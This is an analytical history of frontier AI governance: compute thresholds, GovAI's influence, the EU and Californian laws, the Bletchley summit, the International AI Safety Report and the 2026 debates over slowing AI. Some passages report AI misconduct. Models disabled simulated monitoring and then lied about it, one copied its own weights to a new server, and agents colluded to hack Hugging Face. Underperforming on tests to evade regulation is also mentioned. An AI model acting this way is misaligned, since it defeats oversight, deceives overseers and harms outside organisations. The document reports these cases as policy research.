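Developers can calculate training compute from the design of the model and the amount of data. They usually know the figure before training begins, because a run that uses tens of thousands of chips needs careful planning. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, before the model exists. The companies that rent out computers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or methods. A compute threshold is also difficult to evade. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular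 test to avoid regulation, but training it with less compute would generally make it worse at everything.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips, and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price and left out salaries and earlier experiments, so developing such a model would cost considerably more.

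Compute is only an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risks. Each link has exceptions, and the last also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and recommended it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would have to undergo tests, and the results would determine most of the safeguards.

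Other regulators use similar filters. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society, although a smaller platform might be more harmful. Heim and Koessler also stressed that most rules on AI should not depend on compute. An employer's software can discriminate against women whatever the size of the model behind it.

A regulator can check within minutes whether a reported number of operations exceeds 10^25, but the tests that follow this filter are harder to interpret. In 2025 GovAI's Luca Righetti tried to estimate the risk implied by one kind of test result. He considered a case in which AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might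 rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million for each additional epidemic. The specialists and forecasters who reviewed his work arrived at similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain, and a regulator may never be sure whether a model has raised the risk by that much.

### A worked example

Engineers use a simple approximation for the compute needed to train a language model:

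training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. To predict each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to improve the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

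Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only about a third of the 10^26 used in American measures. The model's developer could therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in California. With the same amount of training text, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

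An Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for training in the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would take about 19 weeks to train this model, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Few organisations could afford this when legislators chose the thresholds.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. A model that has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a third of the EU threshold, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters as the one in the first example.

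### Papers and laws in order

The table lists the main papers and measures by date. The thresholds are in operations.

| Date | Paper or measure | Threshold | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26, as an example | Standards, reporting and enforcement, with licences as an option |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Companies notify the government, share results of safety tests and report how they protect the weights |
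| December 2023 | Political agreement on the EU AI Act | 10^25 | Negotiators settle the main duties for the largest models |
| May 2024 | Heim and Koessler | Assesses both existing thresholds | Compute as a first filter, followed by tests |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | 10^25 | Developers notify the European Commission, test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents; these duties apply from August 2025 |
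| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the bill SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a cost of $100 million | Safety plans, audits and the ability to shut a model down |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order | – | Ends the federal reporting duty |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Safety chapter follows the Act's 10^25 | Explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 becomes law | 10^26; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
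| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety plans and incident reports, from January 2027 |

The 2023 order came less than four months after *Frontier AI Regulation* and used the same number. It also required reports and test results, as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended, though it did not introduce licences. The evidence of GovAI's influence is stronger for this order than for any other rule in the table.

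But the number could easily have come from elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues offered it only as an example and did not derive it from any estimate of danger. In 2023, 10^26 was the first round number above the compute used to train any model known to outsiders, so officials who wanted to cover only the next generation of models might well have chosen it independently.

Others were proposing similar rules. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for governments to track powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that month he and two colleagues suggested international inspections for projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. For overviews of possible requirements, *From Principles to Rules*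 (2024) cites Anderljung and colleagues as well as an October 2023 article by Helen Toner and Tim Fist, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

These proposals were not fully independent. Fist co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which thanks Toner for feedback. Toner had been on GovAI's advisory board. Leung and two other co-authors worked at OpenAI. An official who heard the same advice from a think tank, a company and a research centre might have taken it for agreement among separate experts, when some of them had worked on the same paper. GovAI deserves credit for setting out the idea in detail and bringing many of its supporters together, but there is no good evidence that it alone persuaded the White House.

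### The European rules

The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the figure in *Frontier AI Regulation*, so its negotiators did not simply copy GovAI's example. Heim and Koessler's paper came out five months after the political agreement, too late to influence the choice. They found that both the American order and the EU Act used compute largely as they recommended, but this similarity is not evidence that GovAI influenced the Act.

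Heim and Koessler advised counting only the compute used in the first stage of training, when a developer trains a model on a huge body of text, and leaving out the later training that makes it more useful. They wrote that later training usually needed about 1 per cent as much compute, and that measuring compute again for every adapted version would be a burden. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act includes both stages, and in 2025 California also chose to include later training by the developer.

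Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which gave him more direct influence over an official text than a researcher who only submits evidence. The code calls for developers to assess risks before release, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents, all of which he and his co-authors had recommended in 2023. But the Act already required much of this, other chairs shared the work, and companies, academics and campaigners commented on several drafts. The drafters had no power to decide which models the Act covered. GovAI reports that other members of its staff gave expert opinions on the Act's scope through the Commission's research service.

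### Two attempts in California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm. He argued that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 training operations.

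The main change was in the duties that applied above the threshold. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the earlier bill's audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. This fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only fairly light duties. A more direct source, however, was a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto. Its leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, and its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

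New York later amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. In its annual report, GovAI does not claim to have helped draft either law. It mentions California and New York when it says its researchers plan to study how companies can comply.

### The objection from efficiency

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the research laboratory Cohere For AI, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. She questioned whether compute tracked risk and argued that any fixed threshold could soon be out of date. Hooker was also listed as a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which states that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim.

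Better methods let developers achieve the same results with less compute. In 2023 Ho and colleagues reported that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about tenfold every two years. Cheaper chips account for roughly a factor of two, by Heim and Koessler's figures, and better methods for the remaining factor of five. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 2 × 10^25 in 2025 and 4 × 10^24 in 2027. A threshold set to cover that capability in 2023 would no longer cover it in 2027, and neither would Europe's lower threshold of 10^25.

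Heim and Koessler replied that efficiency gains are ordinary progress rather than evasion. The company with the newest methods will usually also want the largest model, so a threshold would still cover the most advanced systems. Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a formula to do this, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation.

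This answers part of the objection, because a threshold meant to give regulators early warning of new abilities does not have to catch every dangerous model. But once a leading company has shown that a dangerous ability is possible, others may reproduce it with far less compute, and a rule that applies only to the leaders will not cover them. Regulators would then need to rely more on other protections, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Anderljung and colleagues mention in their paper.

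They also noticed a loophole. A company could publish a model just below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until its total training compute exceeded the threshold. The Commission dealt with this in its July 2025 guidelines by giving duties to anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but many useful or harmful changes need much less.

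### Computation at the time of use

In 2024, developers began to sell "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This can make a model considerably more capable without changing its training compute.

Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 8 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as many and may solve problems it otherwise could not. Its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so its legal status does not change.

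Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, which GovAI lists among its 2025 publications, that rapid growth in inference computation could derail regulation based on training compute. GovAI deserves credit for publishing an argument against a policy its own staff had defended. Ord also considered that companies might mainly use the extra computation inside their laboratories to train better models. In that case, a rule that counts all stages of training could still capture some of it.

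Heim and Koessler foresaw part of the problem. They wrote that the first stage of training might become less important, and that improvements made afterwards could already be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. They expected tests to reveal such gains, since testers should try a model in its strongest form. That works for models above the threshold, but the law may not require any test of those below it, so regulators could miss a smaller model that reasons for a long time. Their advice to ignore later training is also out of date. It assumed that later stages used little compute, but by 2025 some developers were using large amounts on them.

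### Newcomers and large companies

A company with billions in revenue can pay the costs of complying with regulation more easily than a start-up can. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licences might concentrate power in the companies that held them. They wanted a clear exemption for models that could not plausibly be dangerous, and action against firms that abused a dominant position.

A fixed threshold protects small firms less as computing gets cheaper. The number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a training run that costs $70 million today would cost about $17 million in four years. Heim and Koessler gave this as a reason to raise the threshold over time, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. A regulator cannot do both, and no formula can determine how much extra risk to accept in return for a lighter burden on newcomers.

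California partly solved this problem by adding a revenue threshold. Developers above the compute threshold have basic duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety plan. This reduces the burden on start-ups, but a well-funded company with little revenue could train a very capable model under the lighter rules.

### How close is too close?

Two of the six people who led the work on *Frontier AI Regulation* were at OpenAI, and one was at Google DeepMind. Another co-author was at Microsoft. Critics could reasonably suspect that the companies were helping to write rules that they, unlike their rivals, could afford to follow.

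Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which political scientists call regulatory capture. They reply that governments need expertise that exists mostly inside companies, and they recommend detailed advice from academics and civil society before any of the proposals take effect, as well as institutions that can resist private interests. They also argue that self-regulation would probably not be enough, which a company trying to avoid regulation would not say. But some large companies may prefer a licensing system to open competition, so supporting regulation does not prove that a company is acting in the public interest.

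Besides writing joint papers with the companies, GovAI's researchers advise them on their safety policies, and its alumni work for them. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sit on GovAI's board, were directors of OpenAI until November 2023, when they voted to dismiss Altman and left the board after he returned. Their conduct gives little reason to think that GovAI's board will simply side with the companies. Still, GovAI has several reasons to stay on good terms with the companies even though it refuses their money, because it advises them, trains their future employees and helps to write the rules that govern them.

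Mengesha (2026) argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and barely cover how companies, governments and operators of power grids or hospitals would act together if prevention failed. He proposed a public register in which each of them would file a plan for various emergencies. Much of GovAI's 2023 proposal also concerns prevention, although it includes incident reports and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. The laws in California, New York and the EU require incident reports too, but someone still has to decide how to respond to them.

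### Thresholds in 2026

The United States has had no federal reporting duty based on training compute since Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. An executive order was the quickest way to put the idea into practice, but also the easiest for a new president to undo. California's law has applied since January 2026. In Europe, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is dangerous, but the developer can argue that it is harmless, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. This arrangement is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler described.

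When the EU's negotiators chose 10^25, only a handful of models had reached it. GovAI's Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that roughly 100 to 300 would reach it by the end of 2028, and that about 45 to 150 would exceed 10^26. If they are right, the European regulator will have to deal with many models that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that would move with the largest training run to date. It would cover a more manageable number of new models, about 15 a year, but developers would find it harder to predict whether a planned model would be covered.

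Leading companies seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders such as academics and journalists often cannot tell which models are above a threshold. Outsiders have to estimate the compute from the hardware, the training time or the performance of the finished model. Regulators can demand the figures but still need staff who can verify them.

California and the EU have both provided for changes to their rules. From 2027 a California state department has to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the Commission can change the European threshold without a new Act. They will have to decide whether to lower the thresholds because smaller models have become more capable, raise them because many of the models above them have proved harmless, or give more weight to other measures such as test results and numbers of users. Heim and Koessler recommended adding these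 other measures as compute became a poorer guide to risk, and the spread of reasoning models has made that advice more urgent.

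## The Bletchley Park summit and the International AI Safety Report

On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. They discussed the dangers of the most capable AI models, signed a declaration and backed a scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. Britain also set up a public body to test new models. Researchers at the centres had been warning about advanced AI for more than a decade, but companies, famous computer scientists and a British prime minister did more to bring the subject to the attention of heads of government.

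### How the warning reached Downing Street

The British government had already promised, in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad human-level abilities whose goals conflict with what people want. That wording is close to the centres' own, but it was one passage in a strategy mostly about growth, skills and investment.

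OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months ministers and voters had tried a program that could hold a conversation and write an essay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and so did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI. No leading company paused. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the award with Bengio, left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

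Ministers also had their own aims. In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, mainly so that Britain would have its own capability and businesses would adopt the technology. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". Under Hogarth, the taskforce focused on testing models for dangerous abilities.

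On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the same three companies signed it. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, and the following week he told a technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

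The order of events suggests that the companies had some influence on Sunak, but he also had his own reasons to hold a summit. Britain had left the European Union and had no vote on its AI Act, so a summit offered a way to lead. Sunak later became an adviser to Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official assessment of that job, records the May meeting and finds no suggestion that he made any decision in office in expectation of the role.

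### What the centres contributed

Several people from the centres took part in these events. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jaan Tallinn of CSER signed the letter calling for a pause, which cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In October, a week before the summit, Jan Brauner, who had worked on the pandemic at the Oxford institute, published a paper on managing AI risks with Bengio, Hinton and others. Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI, joined the taskforce. The government listed GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience among the organisations attending. Ó hÉigeartaigh also led a quick review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that compared six companies' safety policies with the practices the government had recommended.

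GovAI probably had its greatest effect through the term "frontier AI". Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* in early July 2023. Later that month, four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. In September the government renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the summit's official aims also used the word "frontier". This sequence is consistent with GovAI having influenced the government, but some of the paper's co-authors worked for AI companies, so officials could have picked up the term from those companies.

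The Lords inquiry of 2021 made no recommendation on AI, despite CSER's evidence and connections. Two years later, Rishi Sunak held an international summit on it. The centres' access had not improved much in between, but ChatGPT had become available to the public, and two scientists who had helped to invent the technology had said they were afraid of it. Without the centres, Sunak might still have held a summit on AI, though perhaps one about jobs and elections, with less on machines that escape human control.

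### Two days at Bletchley

On the first day, ministers, executives and researchers held roundtables on misuse, unexpected leaps in ability, loss of control and the effects of AI on society. On the second, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies. *Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats* (McElroy, 2023) includes some of the summaries of the discussions. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, reported that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out from future models. She added that restricting or even pausing some development might be appropriate. Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser, wanted off switches that nobody could remove. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly.

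The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but the text mentions neither extinction nor existential risk. It gives developers particular responsibility for safety but creates no legal duties. The inclusion of unintentional harm was still a change, because the centres' own papers for officials in 2018 and 2021 had largely left it out.

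### The testing institute

Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) reported that, a few days before the summit, Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor the technology and share its findings worldwide. The taskforce became the institute. It tests models, often before release, but it depends on companies for access and cannot block a release.

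Some of the institute's staff came from the centres, including Leung, who became its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, another former Oxford researcher, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart in 2024. The institute has far more money than any centre. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the American body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. That implies about $80 million for the British institute, nearly seven times what GovAI spent in 2025.

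The institute can also examine models that outsiders have never seen, which gives ministers evidence that universities can rarely offer. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that other governments then wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

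### How the International AI Safety Report is written

Bengio agreed to chair the scientific assessment that came out of the Bletchley summit. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the report. A combined draft then goes to 24 senior advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to a panel nominated by three international organisations and 29 countries, including China but not the United States. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over the text, so no government has a veto. Britain still has a special position, because staff of its AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research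 institute in Montreal, and the Crown owns the publication.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues want to help governments with what they call the evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. They describe what researchers do and do not know and which safeguards exist, and leave the choice to governments. This makes it easier for rival states to take part, since none has to endorse a licence, a ban or a pause. It also means that a centre that wants the largest models to be licensed can at most hope that the report describes licensing.

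Even without recommendations, a report can influence its readers through its choice of subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026 the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team says it did this after extensive consultation and to complement other assessments, including one by a new United Nations panel.

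### Counting the contributors

The contributor list, which names 33 writers besides the chair, gives a rough measure of the centres' part in the report. The table uses the affiliation printed beside each name, and counts a university affiliation only if the list names an existential-risk centre within that university. GovAI counts as an offshoot because it began inside the Oxford institute. Forethought, where Toby Ord works, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are in a separate column because they share people and funders with the centres but did not begin inside one.

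| Group | Total | University centres | GovAI | Forethought and Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers below the chair | 33 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil society organisations that reviewed the draft | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One of the 33 writers came from a centre or its offshoot under the strict rule, and four (12 per cent) did under the broader one. Most of the others work at universities, AI research groups and think tanks with no such connection.

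Counting people's earlier jobs would raise the figure to at least seven, because Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, used to work at the Oxford institute, and Ben Bucknall and Elizabeth Seger used to work at GovAI. The list also names 71 informal reviewers without giving their employers. At least eight of these reviewers have worked at the Oxford institute, CSER or GovAI, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, Dafoe and Sandberg. Stuart Russell, a senior adviser, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI but is listed only under the University of California, Berkeley.

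All these figures measure presence, not influence. The list does not show who wrote which section, and one person who drafts the pages on loss of control could matter more than ten who comment on something else. Still, no university centre appears by name among the writers, senior advisers or reviewing organisations, and readers would struggle to spot the centres' alumni without already knowing their careers.

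### Two ways to describe a loss of control

Bostrom had reasoned from the goals a very capable machine might have, and cared above all about the permanent loss of humanity's future. Bengio and colleagues begin with loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Three conditions would have to hold. The system would need abilities such as deceiving people, evading monitoring and acting independently for long periods. It would need a tendency to use them harmfully, whether because someone had told it to or because it had acquired the wrong goals. People would also have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so, for instance in control of cloud computing or a power grid.

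This gives officials several places to intervene, much like the three-part scheme that CSER had offered the Lords. It also draws on experiments as evidence of the danger. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done. When given the chance, one model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. But in other tests, models could not reliably complete steps needed for self-replication, such as passing an identity check to rent computers.

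The report's example of a wrong goal is much less dramatic than Bostrom's paperclips. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old location. Its designers wanted it to find the coin, but it had learned to reach a place, and nothing in the training had revealed the difference.

In the International AI Safety Report's discussion of loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find extinction plausible and others do not. They describe loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They do not estimate how many future lives are at stake or argue for what those lives are worth. They name the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener in their history of the concern. They keep the distinctive feature of Bostrom's category of existential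 risk, a harm from which people may never recover, but leave out his moral argument for giving it priority. A government can therefore accept their analysis without accepting longtermism.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics argued from the start that the summit focused on the wrong dangers. Chatham House noted that sceptics complained that warnings about frontier AI drew attention away from jobs and discrimination. Shortly beforehand, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts told Sunak in an open letter that the summit marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

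Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, drew attention to its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about how they saw the various risks. Because participants were randomly assigned to the headlines, differences between the groups' answers should reflect what they read.

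Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read. If talk of extinction distracted the public from those harms, as the critics suggest, concern about them should have fallen, and the sample was large enough that the experiments would probably have detected a sizeable drop. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines soon after people read them, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

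A bigger difficulty is that governments set priorities differently from how people answer surveys. A voter can worry about both discrimination and extinction without giving anything up, but a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions and an institute has a fixed number of staff, so more work on one danger usually means less on another. Officials also respond to allies, companies and current events, and may neglect a problem that most voters care about.

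The official record partly supports the critics. When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year later the International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy from its scope. Neither change proves that fear of extinction was the cause. The British decision was part of a wider turn towards national security, and Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid duplicating other work. They also kept sections on jobs and human autonomy, and they cite a study which found that doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with AI.

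The distraction argument therefore looks weak as a claim about the public, but it is unresolved as a claim about institutions. Testing the claim about institutions would require comparing budgets, staff time and new laws in governments that did and did not emphasise catastrophe. The EU's AI Act complicates the answer because it contains rules on both discrimination and the largest models.

### From safety to security

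The new name also reflected a change in international politics. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive concern with safety. Shamir and Khullar described a general move towards innovation, national self-reliance and competition in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025). By the time the G7 leaders met that June, the American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name. The leaders' main statement on AI concerned prosperity.

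The word "security" suited the centres' worries about hackers and biological weapons better than it suited unintended harm, though the institute continued to study loss of control.

The emphasis changed again at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Three months earlier the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for a global compact on AI with strong human oversight and bans on its use for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Business Standard's *An AI compact* (2025) supported him and cited a UN finding that more than 100 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power. For a country that cannot afford to train a frontier model, dependence on foreign companies may well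 be a more immediate problem than a machine that escapes control. The trend is visible in the summits' official titles, which went from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

By March 2026 some specialists doubted that ordinary diplomacy would produce binding rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, argues that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis, as several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had thought. It examines the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concludes that governments respond best when they can build on existing institutions and monitoring.

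### The argument over slowing down

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister that summer. Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the incoming leader and his team did not regard AI as a priority in itself. Four months after taking office, Burnham told Parliament that the technology was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. People could still stop the agents, so this was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But the agents had acted together against an outside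 company without anyone telling them to. Only months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had described sustained independent operation as beyond current systems.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in their race towards self-improving machines. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then called for an international treaty. Giving up a job to make such a warning lends it some weight, but does not make the forecast accurate.

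Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had helped to write the 2018 report on malicious uses, also changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Four days after the essay appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the US Senate that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, so the centres' vocabulary had reached groups that mainly represent consumers or parents.

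On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, employee-level access for evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026), he wants authorities to be able to stop a company from training or using a model that fails safety standards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

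Anthropic took smaller steps of its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, about four times as long as the postponement. Anthropic's waiting period is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei would require by law.

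Critics attacked these steps. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the original date or the delay, and that the company had listed its shares on the stock market eleven days before the essay and had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complained that Anthropic was racing towards superintelligence while holding itself to a "woefully inadequate" standard. *AI’s existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) argued that when companies warn of existential risks from their own products, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth.

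Self-interest is a fair reason to check Amodei's claims but a poor reason to dismiss his proposals. A leading AI company may gain if the law delays its rivals, but it also loses something if regulators can stop its own training. A vendor exaggerating its product's power for publicity would hardly need to ask for regulators to have that power. The objection about verification is stronger because it applies even if Anthropic is sincere.

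### Who leads the debate now

On the day of Amodei's second essay, the AI Security Institute released its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI at the time of Bletchley. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

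In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four principles:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
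- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

His office named the people behind his concern as the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. It mentioned no university centre.

Much of the content would still have been familiar to researchers at Oxford or Cambridge. Burnham warned of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without people. Good had described the idea in 1965, and Bostrom popularised it in *Superintelligence*. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had recommended reports to government and outside evaluation. By late 2026, however, European and Californian law and the companies' own proposals included similar requirements, so Burnham's advisers could have found them in many places.

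Campaigners have taken over much of the public persuasion, and they use blunter words than the centres usually did. The non-profit ControlAI claims in its *2025 Impact report* to have briefed more than 200 parliamentarians about extinction "without mincing words" and to have gathered over 110 British lawmakers who regard superintelligence as a threat to national security. It also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords. These are its own figures, and a debate doesn't commit anyone to passing a law. But they suggest that CSER's caution about vocabulary suited 2021 better than it would suit the present. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees hoped that the subject would soon sound respectable, and that hope was probably well founded.

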